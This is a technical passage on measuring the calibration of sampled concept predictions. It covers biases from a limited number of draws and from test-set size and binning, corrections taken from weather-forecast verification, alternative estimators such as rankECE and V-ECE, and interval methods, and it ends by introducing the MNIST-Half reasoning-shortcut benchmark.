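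The size of both biases depends on the margin Δ, the difference in probability between the top two answers. Let s be the sum of those two probabilities, and let z = Δ√(L/s), which is roughly the margin measured in standard errors. For small margins, Wang, Xiao and colleagues show that the biases are approximately

same-sample: +√(s/L) · [φ(z) − zΦ(−z)]

held-out: −√(s/L) · zΦ(−z)

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ(−z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below −z. In an exact tie, z is zero. The held-out bias vanishes and the same-sample bias is 0.399/√L for two values, which agrees with the tie calculation above. For a concept with probabilities of 52% and 48% and 100 draws, z is 0.4. The same-sample estimator then reports 54.3% on average and the held-out estimator 50.6%.

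The held-out confidence of 50.6% is too low as an estimate of the top value's probability, which is 52%, but it is right for the values the evaluator actually predicts. With 100 draws, the evaluator predicts the less likely value about a third of the time, so the average probability of its predicted values is 50.6%. A calibrated model would be right at exactly that rate. The held-out number therefore seems the better target for checking the calibration of the predictions actually made.

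### From the confidence to the score

Wang, Xiao and colleagues also derive how far these errors can move ECE. One bound covers the confidence of a single question. If it has K possible answers, either estimator's bias is at most the smaller of

C · √(ln(2K) / (2L)) and (K − 1) · exp(−LΔ² / (2s))

where C is a constant. The left-hand term holds for any margin and shrinks slowly. The right-hand term shrinks exponentially once the margin is large enough for the draws to identify the top answer reliably. For a yes-or-no concept at 60% and 40%, it is 0.14 at L = 100 and about two in a billion at L = 1000. At 52% and 48% it is still 0.45 with 1000 draws. So for most concepts the number of draws stops mattering quickly, and the remaining bias comes from the near-ties.

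The bound on ECE has three parts. Let ε be the average distance between the estimated confidence and the target, and δ the probability that the draws pick an answer whose correctness differs from that of the model's top answer. If the density of the exact confidences never exceeds D, the estimated ECE differs from its value with unlimited draws by at most

δ + ε + 4√(2D(M − 1)ε)

The last term covers cases that change bins. For example, an exact confidence of 0.699 that is estimated as 0.701 moves to the next bin. The proof allows for the largest change such a move could make to the score.

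Since ε and δ both go to zero as L grows, the bound proves that either estimator converges to the right ECE, but it is useless for choosing L. With ten bins, exact confidences spread evenly from 0.5 to 1 (so D = 2) and an ε of 0.016, which is about the largest standard error at 1000 draws, the last term alone is about 3, even though ECE cannot exceed 1. Reducing that term to 5 points would take billions of draws. In the uniform example above, the actual error at 1000 draws is a twentieth of a point. The bound is so loose because it must hold for every possible arrangement of confidences, including ones where a small shift across a bin edge makes errors add up that had previously cancelled. When neighbouring bins are both overconfident, moving a case between them leaves the ECE almost unchanged.

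If the model is overconfident on its small-margin questions and few exact confidences lie near a bin edge, the same-sample ECE exceeds the held-out ECE by the average of √(s/L) · φ(z). When z is below about 0.61, the held-out ECE is closer to the value with unlimited draws. For somewhat larger margins, the same-sample ECE is closer, because the held-out ECE falls further below that value than the same-sample ECE rises above it. For large margins, the two agree.

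The assumption about bin edges fails for exact ties on yes-or-no concepts with ten bins, because 0.5 is an edge. Suppose we split 1000 draws into 500 for choosing and 500 for measuring. The held-out confidences average 50%, but half land just below the edge and half just above, so each of the two bins has its own gap. The ECE is 1.8 points, worse than the 1.3 points of the same-sample estimator with all 1000 draws. With 15 bins, 0.5 falls inside a bin and the held-out ECE drops to about 0.6 points. Held-out measurement removes the inflation but makes each confidence noisier, so it helps only if the bins allow the noise to cancel.

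### Tests on language models

Wang, Xiao and colleagues tested the theory on five commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Mistral. They used three sets of questions: SimpleQA (short factual questions), Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions) and PopQA (questions about obscure people and things). For each question they drew 50 answers. The same-sample estimator used all 50, while the held-out estimator used 25 to choose the answer and the other 25 to measure it, averaged over ten random splits. For comparison, they also asked the models to state their confidence as a percentage. The table gives ECE with ten bins, pooled over the five models.

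| Questions | Same-sample | Held-out | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.323 | 0.311 | 0.458 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.556 | 0.542 | 0.690 |
| PopQA | 0.340 | 0.334 | 0.382 |

Held-out ECE was lower than same-sample ECE for all 15 combinations of model and question set, by between 0.6 and 2.0 points. Eleven of the 15 differences held up when the questions were resampled to check whether chance could explain them. The other four were all on PopQA, where the check used only 466 questions. Held-out ECE was also lower than the ECE of stated confidence in 12 combinations, and higher in the other three.

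A difference of one or two points is small compared with an ECE of 31 to 56. These models often repeated the same wrong answer, and no number of draws corrects that. On SimpleQA, for instance, the Anthropic model had an average same-sample confidence of 83.5% and an accuracy of 48.2%. Fifty draws are enough to measure miscalibration that large. Sampling error would matter far more when comparing two concept extractors with ECEs of 3 and 5 points.

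As the theory predicts, the bias was also largest on questions whose top two answers were close. When those answers were less than about 14 points apart, the two estimators typically differed by about 5 points, roughly four times the difference over all questions. At a margin of 8.65 points, the formula predicts a difference of 4.7 points, and the measured differences on the three question sets were 5.3 to 5.5. At margins of about 20 points, it predicts 2.1 to 2.3, and the measured differences were 1.5 to 1.8. As the number of draws grew from 10 to 50, the difference on small-margin questions shrank slightly faster than the predicted 1/√L.

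The formula matches the measurements well for one with no fitted constants, but the experiment differs slightly from the theorem's setup. The theorem assumes that both estimators choose the answer from the same draws. In the experiment, the held-out estimator chose from 25 draws and the other from 50, which makes wrong choices more common for the held-out estimator. Correcting for this, while keeping the paper's simplifying assumption that the top two answers hold all the probability, raises the prediction at the smaller margin to 5.2 points, very close to the measurements. But it also raises the prediction at the larger margin, which was already too high, to about 3.7 points. The experiment supports the direction and rough size of the biases better than it supports the exact constant.

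### What weather forecasters learned about ensemble size

Meteorologists faced the same problem decades earlier. Many weather forecasts come from an ensemble, a set of simulations that start from slightly different conditions. If 15 of 50 simulations produce rain, the forecast probability of rain is 30%, which is a sampled marginal with L = 50.

Richardson (2001), in *Measures of skill and value of ensemble prediction systems*, studied small ensembles whose underlying probabilities are perfectly reliable. The reliability diagram tilts clockwise because high forecast probabilities are too high and low ones too low, as in the table for eight draws. Richardson concluded that forecasters should not expect reliable probabilities from an ensemble of about ten members, and that anyone comparing two forecasting systems should consider their ensemble sizes before concluding that one has a better model.

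The effect on the Brier score, which averages squared errors, has a simple formula. Ferro, Richardson and Weigel (2008), in *On the effect of ensemble size*, bring together several earlier results. In the notation used here, for independent draws,

expected Brier score with L draws = score with unlimited draws + average of p(1 − p) / L

The added term is the variance of a sampled marginal. It does not depend on the outcome, so it is easy to remove. The exact p is unknown, but p̂(1 − p̂)/(L − 1) equals this variance on average, so subtracting it from each squared error gives an unbiased estimate of the score we would get with unlimited draws.

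In the earlier driving example, the red light was present and appeared in 4 of 10 draws. The squared error is (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36. Subtracting the correction, 0.4 × 0.6 / 9 = 0.027, leaves 0.333. This corrected score is the share of pairs of draws in which both draws are wrong. Six of the ten draws missed the red light, and they form 15 of the 45 possible pairs. The correction needs at least two draws because a single draw can't form a pair.

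Meteorologists call scores with this kind of correction fair scores. The same approach can predict the score for L′ draws from a score computed with L draws. The evaluator subtracts (L′ − L)/(L′(L − 1)) times the average of p̂(1 − p̂). A model sampled with 8 draws can then be compared with one sampled with 1000 as if both had used the same number. In *How many ensemble members are desirable?*, Leutbecher describes a study at the European weather centre ECMWF in which fair scores from two to eight members predicted changes in forecast quality for the full ensemble of 50.

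Without the correction, using a small number of draws rewards overconfidence. The added term p(1 − p)/L shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1, so a model can get a lower expected score with probabilities that are too extreme. With eight draws, the expected score for an event that happens 90% of the time is lowest when the model's marginal probability is about 96%. *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods that minimize an (un)fair score* (2026) notes the same problem with a related score for continuous quantities such as temperature, and warns that the standard correction is valid only if the ensemble members are independent draws from one distribution. Repeated runs of a diffusion sampler on the same input meet that condition.

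Whether to apply the correction depends on the question. *GenCast* (2023), which presents a machine-learning weather model, deliberately scores the probabilities of its finite ensemble without correction, while *Super-Resolving Coarse-Resolution Weather Forecasts With Flow Matching* (2026) reports fair scores so that it can compare ensembles of different sizes. If a driving system will use eight draws per image on the road, the uncorrected score is the relevant one because it includes the noise that users will experience. If the question is whether the network has learned calibrated concepts, the noise is an artefact of the evaluation and should be removed.

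Log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is harder to correct for a limited number of draws. If a concept value never appears in the draws, its sampled marginal is zero, and the loss is infinite if that value turns out to be true. Ferro, in *The effect of ensemble size on verification measures for binary-event forecasts*, notes that an unbiased estimate of the log score exists only for ensembles no larger than the one at hand, so the score with unlimited draws cannot be estimated without bias. Siegert, Ferro and Stephenson (2014), in *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score*, found a correction for forecasts that fit a normal distribution to the ensemble. In their seasonal temperature data, large ensembles drawn from past climate had better uncorrected scores than smaller ones from a physical model, but the correction reversed the order.

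ECE has no comparably simple correction. Sampling always adds the variance of the sampled marginal to the squared error, whatever the outcomes, but the ECE it adds depends on how the exact marginals are distributed, on the bins, and on whether the model is already overconfident or underconfident. With 100 draws, the measured ECE can be off by 0.5 points for one perfectly calibrated model and by 4 points for another, as the table of ties showed.

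The Brier score also helps explain why those two numbers are so different. Meteorologists split it into a reliability part, which measures calibration, and a resolution part, which measures how well the forecasts separate cases with different outcomes. Ferro and colleagues show that when the exact probability is the same for every case, nearly all the increase in the Brier score from using a small ensemble is in the reliability part. When the exact probabilities are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the reliability part accounts for only 2/(L + 2) of the increase, or one fifth at L = 8. The rest is lost resolution, which ECE does not measure.

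### Recomputing the score with fewer draws

No formula gives the error for a real model, so the practical way to check whether there are enough draws is to recompute ECE from subsets of them and see whether it levels off. Wang, Xiao and colleagues did this for their language models with 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 draws per question. On all three sets of questions, the same-sample ECE fell and the held-out ECE rose as the number of draws grew, approaching a common value.

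Other experiments that vary the number of draws are less direct. In *Self-Consistency Boosts Calibration for Math Reasoning*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) varied the number of answers sampled from one language model on school mathematics problems. They used the share of the most common answer as the confidence and found eight draws adequate, but they judged this by the Brier score, not ECE. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) used 200 passes through a network with randomly disabled neurons and found no significant change with 50 or 500. Those passes return probabilities instead of yes-or-no draws, so the result is of little help in deciding how many concept draws are enough.

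If the evaluator keeps the draws from a concept model, the test needs no new network evaluations. On BDD-OIA, 1000 draws for every test image take about 12 megabytes. The evaluator randomly picks, for example, 125, 250 and 500 of the draws for each image, recomputes ECE with the same test images and bins, and repeats this with several random subsets of each size. Keeping the images fixed prevents differences between test sets from obscuring the trend.

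The drop in ECE from 500 to 1000 draws gives a rough estimate of the error that remains. If the error shrinks as 1/L, as in the uniform example, the remaining error is about as large as that drop. If it shrinks as 1/√L, as in a tie, the remaining error is about 2.4 times the drop. For tied values, ECE falls from 1.8 points at 500 draws to 1.3 at 1000, a drop of about 0.5, and 2.4 times that is roughly the 1.3 that remains. A curve that looks flat can therefore still fall further. Subsets of 900 of the 1000 draws are not useful for this test because they are nearly the same as the full set.

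The ECE can also rise with the number of draws. Suppose a model gives 60% to one value of a yes-or-no concept, and that value is right 80% of the time. With exact marginals, the ECE is 20 points, all of it underconfidence. With eight draws, the average confidence rises to 66%, because the evaluator reports the share of whichever value was drawn more often. Accuracy falls to 63%, because that is sometimes the less likely value. The ECE is then only 3 points, compared with 19 points at 100 draws. An evaluator who stopped at eight draws would conclude that a badly underconfident model was close to calibrated.

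## Analysis and simulation: errors from the test set and the bins

The ten invented predictions that illustrated the ECE formula had an ECE of 0.20. A perfectly calibrated model with the same confidences and bins would score about 0.15 on average, because the two bins hold only four and six cases, too few for the share of right answers to reliably match the average confidence. Most of the 0.20 could therefore be due to chance.

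Random variation in the test labels causes error in ECE even when the marginals are exact. It raises ECE because taking absolute values turns chance differences in either direction into apparent miscalibration. Binning lowers ECE because overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin cancel. Using more bins reduces this cancellation but leaves fewer cases in each bin, which increases the noise.

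### The score of a perfectly calibrated model

Suppose a bin holds k cases with confidences close to p, and the model is perfectly calibrated. The share of right predictions is then p on average, with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/k). A normally distributed quantity lies on average √(2/π), or about 0.80, standard errors from its mean. If n test cases fill M bins equally, each bin holds n/M of them, and the expected ECE is about

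0.80 · √(p(1 − p) · M / n)

The 420 image pairs in the MNIST-Half test set give 840 digits, or 84 for each of ten equally filled bins. For a perfectly calibrated model with confidences near 50%, the standard error in a bin is 5.5 points and the expected ECE is 4.4 points. This ECE is a floor set by the size of the test set. The table gives the floor, in percentage points, for two test sets and three levels of confidence.

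| Test digits | Digits per bin | Confidences near 50% | Near 90% | Near 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 840 | 84 | 4.4 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| 1,920 | 192 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 0.6 |

Halving the floor takes four times as many labelled digits. Reducing it to one percentage point takes about 16,000 digits if confidences are near 50% and about 5,700 if they are near 90%.

The floor shrinks as confidences cluster near 100%, because a calibrated model is then almost always right and its measured accuracy varies little by chance. This puts shortcut-aware models at a disadvantage. On 840 digits, a calibrated model that hedges between two values would score 3.5 points worse than one that is 99% sure. The noise is in the labels, so increasing the draws from the model from a thousand per image to a million would leave the floor at 4.4 points.

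Scores also vary around the floor. For 840 digits near 50%, their standard deviation across test sets is about one point, and one in twenty calibrated models would score above 6.2.

The formula treats the 840 digits as independent, but they come in pairs, and a model that misreads one digit of a pair may be more likely to misread the other. In the worst case, the two digits always share a bin and are right or wrong together. The test set is then equivalent to 420 independent cases, and the floors rise from 4.4 to 6.2 points and from 2.6 to 3.7 points.

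Averaging over concepts does not remove the floor either. For a BDD-OIA concept with confidences near 90%, about 4,500 test images and ten equally filled bins give a floor of 1.1 points. Averaging the ECE of 21 such concepts reduces its variance, but the floor stays at 1.1 points because every concept's error is positive.

An evaluator can't recover the real error by subtracting the floor, because the two do not simply add. Suppose that in every bin a model is right about 90% of the time and overconfident by the same amount. Its expected ECE, in points, is then as follows.

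| Real overconfidence | Expected ECE, 840 digits | Expected ECE, 1,920 digits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

When the real error is large, nearly all the measured gaps have the same sign, so the chance errors average out. Subtracting 2.6 points would then turn a correct score of 10.0 into 7.4. When the real error is one point, the expected score is only 0.1 above a perfect model's, far less than the variation between test sets.

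*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) gives an exact floor for squared ECE, which averages the squared gaps. If a calibrated model's probabilities for a yes-or-no event are spread uniformly from 0 to 1, and n cases are sorted into M bins of equal width, the expected score is almost exactly M/(6n). For 840 cases and ten bins, this is 0.002, whose square root is 4.5 percentage points.

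### A test with known probabilities

Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbabilityBench*, observed the same kind of error on text. They wrote programs that generate short memos about invented cases, together with the exact probability of each outcome. In one task, a worker is equally likely to hide a secret letter at a fixed position in a file name or to fill that position with a random letter. The reader knows from the memo only that the secret letter is one of the eight from a to h. Hiding the secret letter always puts one of those eight at that position, while a random fill does so 8 times in 26. If the file name has one of the eight there, the probability that the worker hid the secret letter is therefore 26/34, or 76.5%.

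For two other tasks, peer review and company defaults, Dai and colleagues scored the exact probabilities as if they were a model's predictions. They used ten equal-width bins and repeated the test on ten samples of each size. The estimated error was positive at every sample size but fell towards zero as the samples grew.

Their score was multicalibration error, the largest discrepancy in any bin of any subgroup, such as companies in one sector. They used about 50 subgroups per task. Taking the largest of several hundred noisy discrepancies inflates a score differently from averaging ten of them, so the size of their error does not carry over to ECE. The cause is partly the same, because both scores discard the sign of chance differences.

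### What the bins hide

Unlike the noise in the labels, the cancellation within bins does not shrink as the test set grows. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) proved that with unlimited data, the binned error is never larger than the true calibration error, because averaging within a bin can only cancel errors, not create them. They also showed that for any choice of bins and any model whose output varies continuously with a single input, they could construct data on which the binned error was zero and the true error was at least 0.49.

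Their experiments looked for hidden error in real networks. They took an image classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, adjusted its confidences with a standard recalibration method, and measured the result on 25,000 images. With 15 bins, the calibration error appeared to be about 2 points. Finer bins showed that it was at least twice that. (They used the square root of the squared version, and found the same pattern with ordinary ECE.)

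Finer bins cannot reveal every kind of cancellation. In the earlier example of pooled red lights and pedestrians, the errors cancel at the same confidence, so the true calibration error of the pooled predictions is zero.

### Choosing the number of bins

With unlimited data ECE can only be too low, and for a perfectly calibrated model with limited data it can only be too high. In between, it can err either way. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, bound the two errors separately and add them. For equal-width bins, the average distance between ECE and the true calibration error is at most

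(1 + S)/M + √(2M · ln 2 / n)

where S limits how fast the real frequency can change as the predicted probability changes. S is 1 for a perfectly calibrated model, whose real frequency rises by one point for each point of predicted probability. The left-hand term covers cancellation within bins and shrinks as M grows. The right-hand term covers the noise in the labels and grows with M.

The sum is smallest when the number of bins M grows in proportion to the cube root of the test set size n, and the remaining error then shrinks in proportion to 1/n^(1/3). With a test set eight times as large, the best number of bins therefore doubles and the bound halves. Futami and Fujisawa derive the same rates for equally filled bins and show that smoother calibration curves would not improve them.

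The theory does not determine how many bins to use on a particular test set. The cube roots of 840 and 1,920 are about 9 and 12, but the right multiple of the cube root depends on S, which the evaluator does not know. With S = 1 and 840 cases, the bound is smallest at about 21 bins. Even there, it guarantees only that ECE is within about 28 points of the truth on average, which is too loose for choosing between 10 and 20 bins.

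In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022) fitted smooth curves to the confidences and accuracies of real image classifiers, then used those curves to generate simulated test sets. Because they knew the curves, they could calculate the true calibration error and compare it with the estimates from the test sets. They measured calibration error as the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy.

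One simulation used a perfectly calibrated model with realistic confidences, 200 test cases and 15 equal-width bins. Over a million repetitions, the binned score was systematically well above zero. In other settings, the score was too high or too low, depending on the numbers of cases and bins. The best number of bins grew with the test set, as the theory predicts. The score was less biased with equally filled bins than with equal-width bins.

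Equal-width bins can have a lower floor than equally filled bins. If all of a calibrated model's confidences are near 50% and fall into the same one of ten equal-width bins, the floor for 840 digits is 1.4 points, compared with 4.4 for equally filled bins. But with all the predictions in one bin, their errors can cancel.

Roelofs and colleagues also proposed a rule for choosing M from the data. It increases the number of equally filled bins as long as accuracy never falls from one bin to the next. They assume that a sensible model is at least as accurate when it is more confident, so a drop must be noise.

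To test whether the rule affects decisions, they used each score to choose the best of three recalibration methods for each of ten image classifiers, then compared these choices with those implied by their fitted curves. The choice based on standard ECE matched for three classifiers, and the choice based on the new rule matched for seven. The fitted curves are themselves estimates, so this is weaker evidence than the simulations, but it suggests that bias in the score can lead to the wrong choice of method.

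### Removing the noise from squared gaps

Squared ECE has a simple correction for label noise. On average, the measured squared gap in a bin is the real squared gap plus the variance of the bin's accuracy. For a bin of k cases that share the same chance of being right, an unbiased estimate of this variance is a(1 − a)/(k − 1), where a is the bin's measured accuracy. Subtracting this estimate from each bin's measured squared gap gives the debiased estimator.

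For a calibrated model with 84 digits in a bin and confidences near 90%, the variance is about 0.0011, which gives an apparent error of 3.3 points. The correction makes the expected score zero, so some scores are negative, which means that the test detected no miscalibration.

Kumar and colleagues took this debiased estimator from 2012 work in meteorology. They proved that the number of test cases it needs to reach a given accuracy grows with the square root of M, whereas the number the plain estimator needs grows in proportion to M. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, the debiased estimator did better than their own rule for choosing bins when models were perfectly calibrated, but worse when they were miscalibrated. Debiasing does not correct for cancellation within bins.

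Ordinary ECE has no exact correction of this kind. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) prove this in *V-ECE* for a model that always predicts 50%. If the event happens with frequency θ, the model's true calibration error is |θ − ½|. The expected value of any estimate computed from n yes-or-no labels is a polynomial in θ of degree at most n. The true error has a corner at θ = ½, and polynomials have no corners, so no estimate can have the right expected value for every θ. The correction works for the squared error because (θ − ½)² is a polynomial.

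### Why every estimate needs an assumption

A larger difficulty affects all versions of the calibration error. Suppose a model gives thousands of different confidences, all very close to 0.5. The model might be calibrated, with predictions at each confidence value right about half the time. Or predictions at each value might be always right or always wrong, depending on a separate coin flip made in advance for that value. For example, predictions at 0.50013 might always be right and those at 0.50014 always wrong. In that case, the true calibration error would be about 50 percentage points.

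If no confidence occurs twice in the test set, the labels look like coin flips in both cases. Any method must give the same average estimate for both, so it is off by at least 25 points in one of them. Adding test cases does not help as long as all the confidences are different.

Chatterjee and Barber adapt an earlier theorem to state the general result for the squared calibration error. If a model's outputs cover some interval around a probability c, then for any method and any n, the worst-case difference between the expected estimate and the true value is at least c(1 − c)/2. At c = 0.5 this is 0.125, half the squared error of 0.25 in the coin-flip example.

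An evaluator who computes ECE assumes that predictions with similar confidences are right about equally often. This is plausible for most networks, and nobody expects a concept extractor to behave like the coin-flip example. But the test set used to compute ECE cannot confirm it, so every estimate of the true calibration error depends on an assumption about the model.

Sampled marginals are a partial exception. With 1,000 draws, the marginal of a yes-or-no concept can take only 1,001 values, so a large enough test set contains many cases at each value, and the evaluator can measure the accuracy at each value directly. A test set of 840 digits is much too small for this unless the marginals cluster on a few values.

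### Smoothing and ranking

Several estimators avoid bins. Kernel methods estimate accuracy at a given confidence by averaging over all test cases, with more weight on those with similar confidences. This removes the bin edges, but the evaluator has to choose how quickly the weights fall as the confidences get further apart. Popordanoska, Gruber and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent and Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Proper Calibration Errors*, use this approach for squared and logarithmic errors, with a bias that shrinks as 1/n.

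Smooth ECE averages the differences between outcomes and predicted probabilities over neighbouring predictions, then takes absolute values. It sets the width of the neighbourhood equal to the score itself, so a model with a large error gets more smoothing. The score is related to how far the model is from the nearest calibrated one, and it may differ from the true calibration error even with unlimited data.

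Chatterjee and Barber's alternative, rankECE, sorts the test cases by predicted probability and multiplies the errors of neighbours:

rankECE = (1/n) · Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ)(yᵢ₊₁ − pᵢ₊₁)

Here pᵢ is the predicted probability of the i-th case in sorted order, and yᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 otherwise. For concept confidences, the event is a correct prediction. Two neighbours have nearly the same real gap between frequency and prediction, but their chance errors are independent. These errors therefore average out of the product, leaving roughly the square of the real gap.

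For the ten invented predictions, the sum of the nine products is −0.39, so rankECE is −0.039. A negative value does not indicate miscalibration, although the ECE of the same predictions is 0.20.

The expected value of rankECE is between zero and the true squared calibration error. It is below the true value by at most (V + 1)/n, where n is the number of cases and V is the total amount the real gap rises and falls across the range of predictions. If the gap rises steadily from 0 to 10 percentage points and falls back to 0, V is 0.2, and the shortfall with 840 cases is at most about 0.0014. In the coin-flip example, V is too large for the bound to be useful.

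In simulations with 100 repetitions per setting, rankECE quickly approached the true squared error for a smooth calibration curve, one with ten narrow spikes, and one that oscillated faster and faster. Ten fixed bins missed much of the error on the oscillating curve. With n/20 bins, the estimate stayed biased as n grew, because each bin always held about 20 cases.

Chatterjee and Barber also tested four pretrained classifiers that judge whether Amazon reviews are positive. They took samples of 100 to 10,000 reviews and used a debiased estimate from 50,000 reviews as the reference. rankECE was closer to the reference than the binned estimates were. Ten bins worked well for two of the classifiers and poorly for the other two.

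These comparisons used the plain binned estimate, which still contains the noise that debiasing removes. rankECE has less of an advantage over the debiased version, because using only neighbouring pairs discards information when the real gap changes slowly. By the normal approximation that Chatterjee and Barber derive, a calibrated model with 840 digits near 90% has a rankECE above 0.005 about one time in twenty, which corresponds to an apparent error of 7 points. The equivalent limit for the debiased estimator with ten equally filled bins is about 3 points. The debiased estimator would therefore usually detect a model that was overconfident by 5 points everywhere, which rankECE would usually miss. On small test sets, rankECE is mainly useful when the evaluator suspects errors that would cancel within fixed bins.

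### Estimating only the direction of the error

V-ECE, the estimator that Berta and colleagues propose, uses the same absolute scale as ordinary ECE. It splits the test set into five parts and trains a recalibrator on four of them. The recalibrator is a small model that predicts the real frequency from the stated probability. V-ECE then compares each stated probability in the fifth part with the recalibrator's prediction. If the stated probability is higher, the case contributes the stated probability minus the outcome. If it is lower, the case contributes the outcome minus the stated probability. The process repeats until each part has been held out once, and the score is the average contribution.

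For example, suppose a model assigns 90% to events that happen 80% of the time, and the recalibrator correctly estimates a frequency below 90%. Eight cases in ten contribute 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 and two contribute 0.9 − 0 = 0.9, so the average is 0.1, which is the true gap. The recalibrator only has to get the direction of the error right, so a rough estimate of the frequency is enough. If it gets the direction wrong, the average becomes −0.1. Mistakes can therefore only lower the expected score, and V-ECE is at most the true calibration error on average. Implementations replace a negative total with zero, which slightly weakens this guarantee for nearly calibrated models.

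Berta and colleagues compared 17 estimators on 176 real classifiers for yes-or-no outcomes in 22 tabular data sets. To obtain a known true error, they fitted a separate model to the relation between each classifier's predictions and the actual outcomes, treated the fitted frequencies as the truth, and generated new labels from them. The test sets had 947 to 9,632 cases. The table shows some of the results for absolute calibration error.

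| Estimator | Median ratio of estimate to true error | Share of estimates above the true error |
|---|---|---|
| V-ECE | 0.84 | 27% |
| ECE, 15 equally filled bins | 1.21 | 75% |
| ECE, 15 equal-width bins | 1.33 | 88% |
| Smooth ECE | 1.43 | 87% |
| Kernel estimate | 2.20 | 97% |

The median true error was only 1.2 points, so label noise was large by comparison, and the binned, smooth and kernel estimates in the table were usually too high. The results apply less to badly miscalibrated concept extractors, because label noise matters less when the true error is large. Berta and colleagues acknowledge that the fitted frequencies may be rougher than the real ones.

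Plain ECE with equal-width bins ranked the eight classifiers for each data set by true calibration error better than V-ECE did, with an average rank correlation of about 0.8 compared with about 0.65. An overestimate that all eight share does not change their order, so an evaluator who only wants to know which of several similar models is best calibrated can still use plain ECE. This is riskier if one model gives confidences near 50% and another near 99%, because their floors differ.

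### Intervals from resampled test cases

Evaluators usually use the bootstrap to put an interval around ECE. They draw a new test set of the same size from the existing cases, with replacement, recompute ECE, and repeat this many times. The middle 90% of the values forms a 90% interval.

This bootstrap interval is too high for a nearly calibrated model. The original test set contains calibration gaps that arose by chance, and resampling keeps these gaps and adds new noise. For 840 digits with probabilities near 50%, a perfectly calibrated model has an average ECE of 4.4 points, but its resampled scores average about 6.2. The interval almost never includes the true ECE of zero.

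Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error*, found this problem in simulations with 100 test cases and 1,000 data sets per setting. When the calibration error was small, bootstrap intervals with a nominal coverage of 90% contained the true value far less than 90% of the time. Their method starts from a debiased estimate of the squared error and calculates the interval with different formulas for calibrated and miscalibrated models, because the estimate varies much less between test sets when the model is calibrated. Its intervals had close to the intended coverage. Two other resampling methods also had adequate coverage, but their intervals were wider.

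The method used to compute the interval can change the conclusion. Sun and colleagues estimated a calibration error of 4.5 points for a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease from brain scans and other patient data. The bootstrap interval was 3.0 to 11.3 points, which suggests that the model is miscalibrated. Sun and colleagues' own method gave an interval of 0 to 8.3 points, so the data are compatible with perfect calibration.

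When errors are larger and test sets bigger, the intervals are narrow enough to separate models. Sun and colleagues compared two versions of an image classifier on CIFAR-100. One used temperature scaling, which adjusts all confidences with a single fitted number, and had an error of 5.2 points (90% interval 4.3 to 6.0). The other used focal loss, which gives less weight to easy examples during training, and had an error of 7.7 points (6.8 to 8.4).

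### Reporting the score

An ECE is hard to interpret without the number of labelled cases n, the number of bins M and the type of bins, because the floor and the amount of cancellation depend on all three. For concepts, the report should also give the number of separate inputs, as in "840 digits from 420 image pairs", because cases from the same input may not be independent.

The report should include an interval for the calibration error, computed by resampling whole inputs. For MNIST-Half, the evaluator draws 420 image pairs with replacement and keeps both digits of each pair. For BDD-OIA, all 21 concepts of an image stay together. Resampling concepts separately would treat related errors as independent and usually make the interval too narrow. To compare two models, the evaluator can use the same resampled inputs for both and report an interval for the difference in calibration error.

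A bootstrap interval is too high for nearly calibrated models, so its lower end cannot show that a model is miscalibrated. Showing miscalibration requires comparing the model's score with those of a simulated calibrated model. To simulate one, the evaluator keeps the model's confidences and bins but replaces each real result with a random one that is correct with probability equal to the confidence. Repeating this a thousand times gives the calibrated model's average score and the score it exceeds only 5% of the time.

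Simulating each concept's label independently ignores any dependence between the concepts of one input. If the model generates whole concept vectors, the evaluator can simulate the labels better by using one draw per input as the truth and computing the marginals from the remaining draws. The model is then calibrated by construction, the simulated truth has the same dependence between concepts as the model, and the score also includes the error from the limited number of draws.

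For 840 independent digits with confidences near 90% and ten equally filled bins, a calibrated model has an average ECE of 2.6 points and exceeds 3.7 points about one time in twenty. A measured ECE of 3.5 points would therefore be weak evidence of miscalibration, while 5 points would be hard to explain by chance.

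## Benchmark experiments on concept calibration

On the benchmark tasks used to study reasoning shortcuts, models that treat concepts as independent have concept ECEs of 39 to 88 percentage points. Averaging several models that disagree with each other lowers the score to between 11 and 38 points. The best version of the diffusion model reaches 3 to 5 points on two tasks involving digits, which is close to the noise floor of their test sets. Some of the higher scores are doubtful because the evaluation code had bugs and a few of the published numbers are inconsistent with each other.

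### The digit tasks

In the two digit-addition tasks, MNIST-Half and MNIST-Even-Odd, the concepts are the two digits and the label is their sum. The training data contains only a few sums, which leaves some digits ambiguous.

MNIST-Half uses the digits 0 to 4 and four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. Suppose a concept extractor reads every image of a digit d as the same value r(d), which must lie between 0 and 4. The first sum requires r(0) = 0, and the second then requires r(1) = 1. The other two require r(3) = 5 − r(2) and r(4) = 6 − r(2). Since r(4) cannot exceed 4, r(2) must be 2, 3 or 4, which leaves three readings.

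| Reading | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3-2-3 shortcut | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4-1-2 shortcut | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Both shortcuts get every 2, 3 and 4 wrong.

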